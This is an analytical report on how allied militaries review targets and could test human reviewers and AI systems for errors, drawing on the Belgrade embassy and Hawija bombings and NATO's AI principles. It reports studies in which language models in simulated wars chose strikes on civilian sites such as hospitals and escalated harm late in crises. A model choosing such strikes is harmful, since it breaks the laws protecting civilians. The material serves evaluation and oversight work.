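Suppose 1,000 nominations are wrong and a check misses 10 percent of errors, so it lets 100 through. If a second check has the same miss rate but fails for unrelated reasons, it lets through 10 of those 100. If both checks miss errors only because they rely on the same faulty database, the second lets through all 100.

Most real checks probably share some but not all of their misses. Suppose half of each check's misses come from shared data and the other half are independent. Fifty errors will then pass every check, however many are added. Each check independently misses about 5.3 percent of the other 950 errors, or 50, and two checks together miss about three of those 950.

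| Checks | Errors left if misses are independent | Errors left if half the misses come from shared data | Errors left if all misses come from shared data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Two | 10 | 53 | 100 |
| Three | 1 | 50 | 100 |

In the middle column, the third check removes only three more errors. Adding more allies to the review would remove almost no others, but the review could improve a lot if one ally used a different source of information. Similarly, a second ally's AI system would add almost nothing if it searched the same no-strike list as the first.

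NATO had nineteen member governments in 1999, but the official accounts of the embassy bombing name only American bodies as reviewers of the target. An allied review might well have failed too. Officials in another capital who received a sheet with the words "procurement headquarters" and coordinates would have had no reason to think of China. They would have needed to show the location to someone who knew the city. Pickering said that many NATO diplomats must have been to the new embassy, so such people were not hard to find.

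### Caveats over Libya

A national caveat is a restriction a state places on what its forces may do within a coalition. Some caveats were very broad in the 2011 air campaign in Libya, which NATO led under a UN mandate to protect civilians. Dutch F-16s helped enforce the no-fly zone but did not bomb targets on the ground. Sweden, not yet a NATO member, sent fighters that flew patrols and reconnaissance.

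Eight NATO members carried out the alliance's strikes. A NATO headquarters in Naples chose targets, largely from intelligence that members supplied, and planners at an air operations center in northern Italy assigned aircraft to each one. Any of the eight could refuse a particular target through its officer at the center.

A broad caveat causes little delay because everyone knows about it beforehand, so planners would not assign a bunker to a Dutch pilot. Narrower caveats, such as a limit on expected civilian deaths, require someone to review each target. Recent proposals would make such national rules machine-readable so that software could do part of the review. Individual refusals over Libya are harder to trace than those over Iraq, for which a Dutch inquiry later had access to many of the records.

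### Red cards in the campaign against the Islamic State

A red card holder is an officer who can withdraw a state's forces from a strike. An inquiry by the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2025) describes how this worked in Operation Inherent Resolve, the American-led campaign that began in 2014.

American analysts did most of the early work on a planned strike against a fixed target. Intelligence agencies, including the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, each recorded whether they agreed with the analysis. Other staff chose a weapon and estimated the collateral damage. A coalition working group, which the red card holders attended, then validated the target. One board assigned it to a coalition member, and another gave final approval. The commander of CENTCOM held the authority to strike until the end of January 2015, when it passed to the coalition's commander in Kuwait.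 The process usually took weeks and sometimes months.

The Dutch red card holder was a pilot stationed at the air operations center in Qatar. He checked each proposed strike against the law of war and Dutch rules, which allowed no expected civilian casualties. He could accept a strike if the estimate predicted damage to buildings but no harm to civilians. If it predicted any harm to civilians, he had to refuse or consult the Dutch commander in Jordan, who could ask The Hague. The pilot could also request a change to the strike, such as carrying it out at a different hour.

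The commission found only a few refusals, compared with roughly 3,000 missions and more than 2,100 uses of weapons in the Dutch government's totals, published in Officiële Bekendmakingen. After consulting The Hague, the Dutch declined to bomb a chlorine gas plant because the estimate showed a risk to civilians. In May 2015 they turned down another target after extra video showed civilians nearby. The commission found no sign that a Dutch officer used a red card once a strike was under way. The real number of refusals is probably higher, because red card holders sometimes said no when planners first asked them about a target. A red card did not rule out a strike, since the coalition could offer the target to someone else.

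From the start, Denmark sent a red card holder, a legal adviser and an intelligence officer to Qatar. A Danish officer told the commission that when Denmark refused a mission, it was usually because the intelligence officer thought the evidence was too poor. The Dutch had no intelligence expert there until mid-2016, and their legal adviser was in Jordan until late June 2015. Until May 2015 they also had only one red card holder, who worked about 16 hours a day without days off.

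Reviewing targets was also becoming harder. In 2015 the Dutch began using a small precision bomb that only they and the Americans had in the coalition, and planners gave them more targets in towns. Dutch weapon uses in urban areas rose from about 24 a month to about 67. An ally with more precise weapons may therefore need more reviewers.

### The bombing of Hawija

On the night of 2 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed a car-bomb factory in the Iraqi town of Hawija. The explosives inside blew up, destroying much of the surrounding industrial area and killing at least 70 civilians. People both lived and worked in the area, and some were refugees.

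The coalition had identified the right building. Analysts had watched the site since December 2014 but did not know how much explosive it held. The American method for estimating collateral damage excludes secondary explosions because nobody can predict them consistently, and leaves the commander to allow for them. The commission concluded that the American commander had knowingly taken a risk.

The Dutch used their power to move the strike from nine in the evening to midnight, when fewer people would be about. But they approved it after an American assessment that civilian casualties were unlikely at night, according to DutchNews' *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025). An addendum by the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2026) shows how little the Dutch could check. In October 2014, before a different strike, a Dutch officer in Qatar noted that he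 had to trust the American collateral damage calculation because he was not allowed to see it. The United States shared its most sensitive intelligence only with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The rules later loosened a little, and Dutch officers could sometimes read over an American colleague's shoulder.

The Dutch review was close to the last column of the table. Even the American evidence may have been less varied than it looked. Four reports identified the site as a car-bomb factory and weapons store, but the Americans blacked out the sources, so the commission could not tell whether these were four separate observations or one repeated. Seeing the calculation might not have helped the Dutch much, since it left out the explosion that killed people. An intelligence officer who could ask how much explosive such a factory usually holds would have been more likely to help.

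Dutch military intelligence had warned the head of the armed forces about this weakness in 2014. It estimated that a stronger position would take dozens of extra full-time staff, a few million euros and nine months to a year.

### Did the vetoes help?

One argument for the vetoes is that NATO stayed together in 1999 and achieved its aims without losing anyone in combat. Cohen and Shelton (2000), the American defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, credited "a cohesive alliance" for this outcome. Governments feared that civilian deaths would turn their publics against the war, and target reviews gave them some control over that risk. GAO suggests that departures from American doctrine such as these vetoes may have kept the allies united. Some senior officials doubted that the bombing would have begun if every ally had expected it to last almost three months.

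Many American officers thought the restrictions hampered the campaign too much. Some estimated that the restrictions as a whole made it two to three times longer. They argued that gradual bombing gave Yugoslavia time to adjust, put pilots at risk for minor targets and perhaps caused more damage overall. These are guesses about how a campaign without the restrictions would have gone, and GAO interviewed only American participants. Target reviews were only one of the restrictions, which also included unclear aims and the decision to rule out ground troops.

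The later campaign drew similar complaints. In 2015 an American air force official said that three quarters of bombing sorties were returning without dropping a weapon because of the aim of causing no civilian casualties. But many aircraft were waiting to support ground troops and would have returned with their bombs whenever nobody called for a strike, so that aim does not explain all of those returns. Iraqi officials also wanted more strikes, but a Dutch or Danish veto did not stop the United States from carrying out a strike itself.

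Vetoes may plausibly lead states to act outside the coalition, but there is little evidence that they do. In 1999 the United States kept its stealth aircraft and cruise missiles on a separate American tasking order, but secrecy about the aircraft would explain this at least as well as impatience with allies. If vetoes do have this effect, fewer people outside the country carrying out the strike see the target beforehand.

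A veto's value in keeping strikes lawful seems to have depended largely on the information behind it. The Danes could reject bad intelligence because they had someone who could assess it. The Dutch had the same formal power at Hawija, and the commission judged that their officers used it carefully.

### What depended on time

Most of these checks took days. During the Kosovo campaign, reviews by allied capitals often took two weeks. Before a planned strike in Iraq, drones sometimes watched a site for a week or more to learn when civilians came and went, although the commission could not establish a fixed minimum observation period. Votes by several intelligence agencies, requests for new video and a consultation with The Hague take at least hours.

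When ground troops in Iraq asked for help, the red card holder could refuse quickly, judging the request by radio and sometimes with live drone video. The pilot was only a few kilometers from the target and could still call off the attack. On 17 October 2014, two unidentified vehicles appeared after a Dutch pilot had released a laser-guided bomb, and the pilot steered it onto empty ground. Planned strikes had far more review beforehand, but there was usually less chance to stop them at the end. Pilots often released their weapons from too far away to see civilians, and satellite-guided bombs could not be steered away. According to DutchNews, a former defense minister had told parliament that the Hawija pilot could have aborted the strike, but the commission found that the pilot had no say.

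Limits agreed in advance also sped up decisions. The Kosovo commander's ceiling of 20 civilian casualties and the Dutch limit of zero let an officer decide without consulting a national capital. The slow step was estimating how many civilians were there, which both limits still required.

The Kosovo procedure would have been too slow for the war against Iran. If 64 percent of the 342 targets struck on an average day had needed a two-week review, about 3,000 targets would have been under review at any time. Allies could review only a sample, or only targets above an agreed level of risk, but they would have to decide beforehand which targets could be struck without their review.

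## Testing whether human reviewers and AI models catch targeting errors

The reviewers at Belgrade and Hawija learned that their checks had failed only after the strikes. A test can reveal such failures earlier. The simplest test is to plant known errors among ordinary target files and count how many the reviewers find. Allies need something like this before they can share a standard, because otherwise each has to trust the others' claims that their checks work.

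A test needs to count both the wrong targets that reviewers approve and the valid targets that they reject. A reviewer who rejects every target approves no wrong ones but is useless to a commander. Researchers have measured parts of this, though mostly with students and with language models in simulated wars.

### How cadets responded to AI advice

Automation bias can lead people to act on a machine's wrong recommendation, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's good output and rely on their own judgment. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

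They tested both faults on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022, all of whom were 25 or younger and had attended university. Each participant saw ten pictures of aircraft and had 10 or 7 seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each one was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, a supposed teammate then gave an opinion, and the participant could change the answer. The teammate was either an AI or a human analyst, and the instructions described it either as extensively tested or as still in testing. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

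Kahn and colleagues judged accuracy only on the easier rounds, in which participants could see everything they needed to identify the aircraft. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. The two groups failed to follow correct AI advice at nearly the same rate, 44.4 and 45.1 percent.

These percentages probably cover every easy round with AI advice, although the paper describes them as covering rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. The 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, about 44 percent of them with AI advice, which would produce about 519 rounds, and the paper counts 516. If the percentages do cover all of those rounds, 3.9 percent understates the danger, because many of the rounds had no bad advice to follow. A separate analysis of only the rounds with wrong advice predicts rates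 of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. The 44 percent would also include cadets who were right from the start and had no reason to switch, so it is weak evidence of aversion.

The cadets did resist bad advice better than the public, but the reason is less clear. Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the difference, though they did not test this. The cadets were also better at the task, with 77 percent correct in practice against 52 percent for the public, which is barely better than guessing. The difference in resisting bad advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. The cadets also took the test three years after the public, when AI tools were much more common. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part, and cadets are not experienced targeting staff. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission.

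Participants from West Point changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the teammate was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when it was not. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-placed trust, but the description had no connection with whether the advice was right. A certificate shared by an ally would probably make reviewers more willing to accept an output, including a wrong one. Similarly, earlier research that the paper cites found that people made more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

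The easy rounds also gave participants a correct guide to check the advice against, whereas the reviewers in the Belgrade case had databases that listed the embassy at its old address. To imitate that, an experimenter would have to give some participants a faulty guide and see whether they looked for another source.

### Language models in simulated wars

Targeting software may now include a language model, as Maven included Claude, so allies may want to test the models too. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Their makers have since replaced these models, which date from 2024 and 2025.

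Each simulation had six fictional countries, all run by the same model, and lasted 14 turns. On each turn, a country could take up to three actions from a list of 30, ranging from diplomacy to air strikes. Possible targets included military sites, "dual-use" sites such as bridges and power stations, and civilian sites such as hospitals and refugee camps.

Drinkall's legal measures count the civilian and dual-use strikes in each run. A strike on a purely civilian target appears to break the rule of distinction, while a dual-use strike may be lawful if it passes the proportionality test. The moral measures assign each civilian or dual-use target a fixed death toll averaged from three real attacks, such as 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital. Drinkall recorded the average toll of the strikes each model chose and the worst single strike in each run.

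| Model | Runs with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run | Expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 1 to 4 | Same, turns 10 to 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 67% | 3.47 | 17.43 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | about 33% | 1.50 | 16.83 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 17% | 0.90 | 14.77 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

The six countries could take up to 252 actions in a run, so civilian strikes were a small share even for Llama, at about 1.4 percent if it used all 252. Only the difference between Llama and Gemini in the number of civilian strikes was statistically significant. Perhaps the more useful finding is that all three models chose more harmful strikes late in a crisis than early on, which a single-question test would miss.

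Half the options on the menu were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. No officers played the same game, so there is no human score for comparison. The simulation also left out false and missing information. That matters a great deal for a pre-strike check, because a model that never picks "hospital" from a menu could still approve a strike on a hospital that a database lists as a barracks.

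### Newer tests of the models

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and American military ethics rules. GPT-4o got 95.4 percent right but had chosen civilian strikes in about a third of Drinkall's runs, so a model can evidently answer questions about a rule correctly and still break it during a long crisis. Some of the questions are very easy. In one, about an attack likely to kill 15 civilians, a wrong option states that civilians killed incidentally have no protection under any circumstances. Another question, about the paperwork for generals' financial disclosures, is unrelated to targeting.

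Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *WARBENCH*. They asked nine models for military plans in 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, and measured how often the plans complied with the law when a legal constraint applied. Claude Opus 4.6 complied 92 percent of the time, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85 percent. Small models that can run on a laptop complied 31 to 38.5 percent of the time. Li and colleagues ran these tests in January and February 2026, and AI companies have released stronger models since.

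Li and colleagues found that most violations came from failing to notice a constraint, such as a building's protected status, rather than from noticing it and going ahead anyway. The plans were also worse in towns, where Claude scored 0.80 out of 1, compared with 0.94 in open country. Three of the nine models under test also graded the answers, including their own, using checklists from military lawyers.

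None of these tests measures whether a model can find a mistake in a target file, which is what it would need to do in a pre-strike check. A tester could give a model the file for a supposed naval building, include a satellite image showing a play area, and ask for reasons not to strike. A model that reliably noticed the play area would be useful as a second reviewer, even if it made poor command decisions.

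### Testing the whole workflow

Shoker and Dorsey argue that testing the model alone misses much of the risk. They want militaries to test it together with its data, its interface, the staff who use it, the command structure and the pace of work. A model that does acceptably on a fixed set of questions may perform very differently when staff have thousands of outputs to deal with and only seconds for each. Frontier AI companies largely set their own safety standards, and the tests they use to decide whether a model is safe to sell do not cover targeting support or the law of war. Company tests also tend to miss deskilling. An analyst who spends two years confirming software labels may get worse at reading satellite images.

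The reported failures at Minab support this argument. Separate tests of the software and of the database warnings might have found nothing wrong with either. Testers would have had to put commanders under similar pressure to find out that they would override the warnings.

A workflow test might have one shift of targeting staff review files with planted errors at wartime pace, using the real software, while another shift works at half that pace. The difference in errors caught would show how many more errors staff miss at the faster pace. Some of the errors should be in the official database, so that reviewers can find them only by checking other sources.

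Such a test would have to be large, because reviewers who catch every planted error in a small test may have been lucky. The table gives the highest miss rate consistent with a perfect score, at 95 percent confidence.

| Planted errors, all caught | Highest miss rate still consistent with the result | Files needed if 5% contain an error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 200 |
| 60 | 5% | 1,200 |
| 300 | 1% | 6,000 |

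At one person-hour per file, the largest version would take 6,000 person-hours. Planting errors in a bigger share of the files would take less time, but reviewers would come to expect errors and look harder than they do in a war. Allies could also split the work, with ten of them planting 30 errors each to reach 300, although one ally's weak check might not show in the combined figure.

Allied staff have already taken part in joint experiments on how AI could improve decisions in battle. The US Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes a two-week trial in Las Vegas in which air battle managers worked with companies and software developers. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that Canada and the United Kingdom joined the American experiments in the same 2025 series. Adding planted errors to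 a future round would probably be a small change.

### The case for control in design

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, takes a different view in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute. He argues that last-minute human review is least reliable in combat, where time is short and mistakes can kill. Suppose that intelligence links a threat to a white van. An operator who sees a white van has to judge it by its movements, the time of day and what is nearby. Santoro argues that if these cues are reliable enough to guide a person, developers can in principle build them into a model, and if they are not, a tired operator's intuition is no better. He wants humans to decide how to balance missed threats against civilian deaths when they design the system. Operators would then watch for signs that the system as a whole was going wrong, instead of second-guessing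 each decision.

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, also thinks that having a person oversee a machine gives a false sense of security. Her example is the F/A-18 fighter, whose pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the computer is more reliable. The comparison with targeting is limited because a flight computer works from direct measurements, and everyone quickly learns whether the launch succeeded. Targeting software has to infer what is inside a building, and its users may never find out whether it was right.

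Santoro's argument is strong when the reviewer has only the information the system has, because another 43 seconds in front of the same screen will not add much. It is weaker when the reviewer knows something else, as happened before the Belgrade bombing, when one intelligence officer remembered where the procurement headquarters really was and nobody had put that in the file. Watching for general failures would not help much either if the error is one school among 1,000 correct targets, because the overall pattern would look normal.

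He also takes the time pressure as given. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) disputes this, arguing that an armed force that chooses a faster method cannot legally use the resulting lack of time to excuse skipped precautions. The white van is also a poor model for most of the targets in Iran, which were not dynamic.

Either approach requires measuring how often the system and its users make mistakes. Without those measurements, a designer can't set the balance between missed threats and civilian deaths that Santoro wants humans to choose in advance.

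### Common test sets, protected emblems and incident reports

Human Rights Watch notes that militaries are fielding AI before anyone has tested it to a universally established standard. It wants a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until safeguards are in place, and a process for states to develop common good practices on testing, legal reviews and reporting. Within the United States, the Pentagon lacks standardized, comprehensive benchmarks for AI safety, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*.

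American, Indian, European and Chinese experts drew up the fullest list of common practices, 22 in all, during nearly two years of unofficial talks. *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, summarizes them. The full text, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, recommends that armed forces retest a system before each move to a different environment, check whether operators can really supervise it in the field, and test the assembled system as well as its parts.

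It is encouraging that experts from rival powers could produce such a text, but the text does not bind their governments. It also leaves the hardest numbers to testers, who must specify the "negligible limits" for errors from generative AI in critical systems. One army could allow one error in 100 and another only one in 10,000, and both would comply.

A common test set would narrow that gap, because every ally would run the same files and report the same kinds of counts. Allies would have to keep some files secret from providers, who could otherwise train their models to pass. Li and colleagues faced a similar problem and removed scenarios that models appeared to have memorized.

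Protected emblems would be a good first thing to test. Just Security's April 2026 article *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* notes that the Pentagon does not specifically require targeting algorithms to recognize aid workers. The article proposes pass/fail tests in which the software must not recommend a strike when a red cross, red crescent or red crystal is present. It also proposes that the International Committee of the Red Cross set up a working group on training data and standards for recognizing the emblems and humanitarian staff.

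Pictures of emblems are not secret, so allies could share this test more easily than most. They would still have to agree on details, such as whether software passes if it finds 98 emblems out of 100, and how faded or partly hidden an emblem can be. The test would cover only some of the danger, because many schools and clinics have no emblem on the roof and aid organizations often use their own logos. An enemy could also paint a red cross on an ammunition truck, so a person would need to be able to examine targets the software had ruled out.

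Incident reports would supply new cases for the tests. The 22 practices include common standards for investigating serious incidents, covering which ones to investigate and whether an investigation should extend beyond one country. Just Security calls for Congress to make the Pentagon disclose which targeting algorithms played a part in civilian harm, including those that only gave advice. Allies would learn more if the reports also included near misses, such as a school that a reviewer removed from a target list the day before a strike. Governments would probably find near misses easier to admit to, and reports of them would show which checks worked.

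### Accepting an ally's tests and weapons reviews

American practice shows how many separate reviews an ally might have to accept. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) distinguishes three processes that draw on the same evidence. A law-of-war review, which the United States has carried out as a matter of policy since 1974, determines whether troops could use a weapon lawfully. Senior officials also review autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09, before development and again before fielding. Testing establishes what the system can do.

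Allies could share test results more easily than legal conclusions. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each state that adopts a weapon to review its legality, so a Dutch lawyer could not simply rely on an American review. But she could use the test results behind it if they came with enough detail, including the model version, the region and sensors, the pace of work, and how many planted errors staff caught and missed.

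Allies have shared test facilities before. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, lists an agreement that allowed Canada to test the air-to-ground weapons of its CF-18 fighters at American air bases from November 2006 to November 2026. A bomb will behave in much the same way years after it is tested, but a provider may retrain an AI model every few weeks, so the model's test results may go out of date much sooner.

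Wood and Hamilton propose conducting the review during development. Governments would place legal and operational advisers inside defense companies, and the companies could consult them at any time. The advisers would probably catch some problems early, when they are easy to fix. But a company that suspected a weakness would not have to ask the advisers about it, and an ally is unlikely to treat private advice as proof. The proposal would help allies more if the advisers also kept a record of test results that other governments could inspect.

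### Secret data, changing models and new theaters

A realistic target file can reveal what a country's satellites can detect and which phones it can intercept. CSET's *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* lists the sensitivity of data exchanges among the obstacles to allied work on AI, and finds that testing is underrepresented in that work. Allies could use invented files or old strikes whose details are already public. Both are less realistic, and the public strikes may be in a model's training data. Each country could instead run the common test on its own secret data and report only the counts, but the others would have to trust that it had planted difficult errors.

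Updates also complicate testing. A guidebook from the US Department of Defense (2025) warns that rapid changes to a system make it hard to generalize from particular tests. Wood and Hamilton add that a provider may produce the next version before testing of the current one is finished, and that even a small change in training can alter a model's behavior. Banning updates would deprive models of recent battlefield data, which they benefit from. A more practical rule might be to rerun the automated tests on every version, and to repeat the slower tests with staff after a major change or a drop in the automated scores.

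Even a model's name and version may not be enough to identify what was tested. Li and colleagues compressed small models to run on limited hardware. After compression, Llama 3.2's legal compliance fell from 31 percent to 7.5 percent, although it was nominally the same model. An ally that runs a compressed copy on a field laptop could not rely on test results from the full version.

Test results may also fail to carry over from one war to another. Just Security describes how American software learned to look for signs of car bombs in Afghanistan. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine other civilians after he loaded his car with water jugs that the military reportedly mistook for explosives. The article suggests that software may have matched his actions to a car-bomb pattern, but nobody has established that it did. The article also proposes that commanders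 certify before deployment that the software can account for local aid groups and civilian conditions. Certifying this would require local test files, which are scarcest at the start of a war.

Smaller allies will find all of this harder to do. The Next Web's *Pentagon AI chief says US allies lack the resources to keep pace* (2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, thinks NATO and Five Eyes partners cannot match American scale. (The Five Eyes are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence.) A small country could not run a 6,000-file test alone, and if it simply accepted American results, it would be in much the same position as the Dutch at Hawija. It could still run a small test with errors it chose itself. Ten errors would usually be enough to expose a very bad check, because reviewers who miss a third of all errors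 have less than a 2 percent chance of catching all ten.

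## NATO's principles, certification standard and shared targeting software

A small country that cannot run its own large test might expect NATO to organize one. The alliance agreed on principles for military AI in 2021, and in February 2023 it began work on a certification standard that would turn them into concrete checks. The standard was due by the end of that year, but at the end of November 2026 NATO's public timeline still showed only that the work had started. Meanwhile, the alliance has bought AI targeting software and is developing more.

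### The six principles

In October 2021, the defense ministers of NATO's then thirty member countries endorsed the alliance's first AI strategy. It commits those countries to six "principles of responsible use", which leave a lot undecided in a case like the warehouse.

| Principle | What members committed to | What it leaves open at the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Follow national and international law | Whose national law applies if one ally supplies the output and another the aircraft |
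| Responsibility and accountability | Use appropriate judgment and care, with clear human responsibility | Whether the analyst, the commander or the pilot is responsible |
| Explainability and traceability | Make AI "appropriately understandable and transparent" | What the officer must be able to see or record |
| Reliability | Define each use explicitly and test the system for it throughout its life | How many misidentified buildings are acceptable |
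| Governability | Detect unintended consequences and be able to switch the system off | How many errors should lead to a shutdown, and who orders it |
| Bias mitigation | Take active steps to minimize unintended bias | Which biases to test for |

Of NATO's principles, reliability comes closest to a usable check. If each use needs its own definition and tests, an ally that tested its software for counting trucks would have to test it again before using it to nominate warehouses as targets. McDermid's *Encoded Bias* gives the example of biased software that mistakes civilian men for combatants.

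The principles apply to every type of AI, including software that only advises, which most of the UN talks on autonomous weapons leave out. In October 2022 the ministers added an Autonomy Implementation Plan, in which NATO applies the same six principles to autonomous systems that use AI and endorses the guiding principles that states agreed in UN weapons talks in 2019. The published summary adds no tests that a target must pass.

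In December 2021, David van Weel, then the NATO official responsible for emerging security challenges, said that principles "need to be verifiable", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NATO’s Plan to Grow Trust in Military AI*. He wanted test centers at universities where allies could check an AI system against common protocols. NATO's *Innovation and technology* reports that DIANA, the alliance's program for defense start-ups, had 182 test centers in its network in March 2024, up from 90. Testers also need criteria for deciding whether a system passes.

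NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024, largely to take account of generative AI. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) noted that the official summary gave few details. The summary's commitments to adopt AI are firmer than its commitments to check it. NATO wants "measurable steps" to bring AI into allied forces, through commitments in its defense planning process. For responsible use, it wants "a growing range of standards, assessment templates, review processes" and other tools, but the summary gives no number or date. NATO also wants the main elements of an alliance-wide system for testing AI.

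American policy has since moved away from the consensus behind the principles. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, argues that European governments had assumed that AI-enabled weapons bought from the United States would follow the principles. It says that under the second Trump administration, Washington set aside many of the concerns behind the strategy in favor of speed. Certification would be more useful now than in 2021, because European buyers can no longer assume a shared approach.

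### The certification standard

The Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which the ministers agreed to set up in October 2022, is responsible for writing the standard. Each NATO member nominates one person, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society. The board first met on 7 February 2023. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023), the standard would include quality controls and help companies and institutions keep new projects in line with international law and NATO's values.

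The certification standard is now almost three years late. NATO's timeline, updated on 30 November 2026, lists the board's first meeting but not the completion of the standard. McDermid also describes the certification framework as still in development. NATO may have finished a version without publishing it, although a secret standard would be of little help to the companies that are supposed to follow it. NATO does keep some of this work private. In 2024 a Pentagon official said that his team and NATO had jointly developed a checklist for responsible AI, mapped to NATO's principles, and that the NATO version was not public, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency — even allies*.

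In the board's founding document, NATO calls the standard a "process standard", which normally means that it covers how people develop and manage a system rather than how often the system is right. A provider could document its training data, hold every required review and still sell a model that mistakes flour depots for rocket stores. A certificate might also make officers more willing to accept wrong outputs, as the West Point experiment suggested.

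Despite its name, the standard would also bind only NATO's own commands and agencies, which NATO calls the NATO Enterprise. They would have to comply once the board issued it. Until then, the people in charge of their AI projects periodically assess themselves against the six principles. Member states may use the board's tools if they wish. Software that NATO owns would need a certificate, but the system that flagged the warehouse would not, because it belongs to a member state, even though the strike is under NATO command.

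Certification could still save allies a lot of work. The Pentagon official hoped that a country could accept a model that an ally had certified through a similar process, instead of repeating the certification itself. This reciprocity would be most valuable to small countries, but they would need to see the test results behind a certificate to judge it.

### How a NATO text becomes national practice

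If the board finished its standard and governments wanted to apply it to their own forces, they would usually do so through a NATO standardization agreement (STANAG). National experts in a working group draft the text, and NATO asks each member to ratify it. A member can ratify it in full, decline, or ratify with a reservation that identifies the part it will not implement or will implement only within limits. When enough members have ratified, the NATO Standardization Office publishes the agreement. Members then implement it through their own orders, training and purchases. NATO also issues standardization recommendations, which are optional and do not need ratification.

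Ratification can hide large differences in practice. Suppose a STANAG banned strikes that rely on an image more than 48 hours old:

- Ally A ratifies with a reservation for dynamic targets.
- Ally B ratifies in full but will not implement the rule until it replaces its software in 2029.
- Ally C implements the rule at once, but counts the 48 hours from when an analyst processed the image rather than from when the satellite took it.

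All three allies have ratified the same text, but the eleven-day-old image of the warehouse could still support a strike by Ally B, or by Ally C if an analyst processed it yesterday. Allies would notice the reservation because it is in writing, but until something went wrong, they might not learn that Ally C counts an image's age from when it is processed. A common test that included a few out-of-date images would quickly reveal the difference.

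Members agree on doctrine in a similar way, and it also leaves room for national variation. The November 2021 edition of AJP-3.9 came out a month after the AI principles and a year before ChatGPT. Its checks, from target validation to positive identification, should still apply to a target nomination whether an analyst or a model produced it.

British targeting policy rests on two national documents as well as AJP-3.9, and a separate policy deals with responsible AI, according to *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London. The study also describes time-sensitive targets, which are within reach only briefly, so commanders must give them priority or accept more risk. Neither the six principles nor the published plans for the certification standard limit how much more risk commanders may accept.

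### Maven and Next Generation Targeting

NATO bought its own version of Palantir's Maven Smart System in 2025 for Allied Command Operations, the command that runs its military operations. Tollast and colleagues describe Maven as one of several platforms that combine formerly separate systems in common software and reduce the number of targeting staff needed. A shared platform should help allied officers see the same target file, but it does not determine how carefully they check it. If NATO uses Palantir's collateral tool, its members will have to agree on the search radius and the other settings, or let someone at headquarters choose them.

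The alliance is also developing Next Generation Targeting, a project that would connect national systems rather than replace them. It is a 2026 priority of Allied Command Transformation, the command that prepares NATO for future wars. The command's *Next Generation Targeting Helps NATO Move Faster from Information to Decision* (2026) states a goal of cutting the time to a decision by more than half. The command scheduled trials for June, September and October 2026.

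NATO describes the safeguards only briefly. NATO Allied Command Transformation says the project will feed the rules of engagement, the commander's intent and "legal thresholds" into the automated system, and that human judgment will remain "the ultimate authority". It also says the project reflects NATO's emphasis on explainability, traceability, reliability and meaningful human control. The command's descriptions do not mention a no-strike list, a maximum age for images or a comparison with an independent source.

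Building the rules into the software would help prevent some errors. A program can reliably block a strike within 200 meters of a listed clinic, whereas a tired person might forget to check. But the rules won't catch a flour depot mislabeled as a rocket store, because the software will check it as a rocket store.

NATO gives the example of a system that reduces 10,000 potential targets to a list of 1,000. If 5 percent of the 10,000 are misidentified, and the ranking is unrelated to whether the identifications are correct, about 50 of the 500 errors will be on the shorter list. There could well be more, because a bakery's flour store labelled as a major rocket depot looks like an important target. The shorter list helps commanders by giving them fewer targets to examine, but they should not assume that it is more accurate than the rest.

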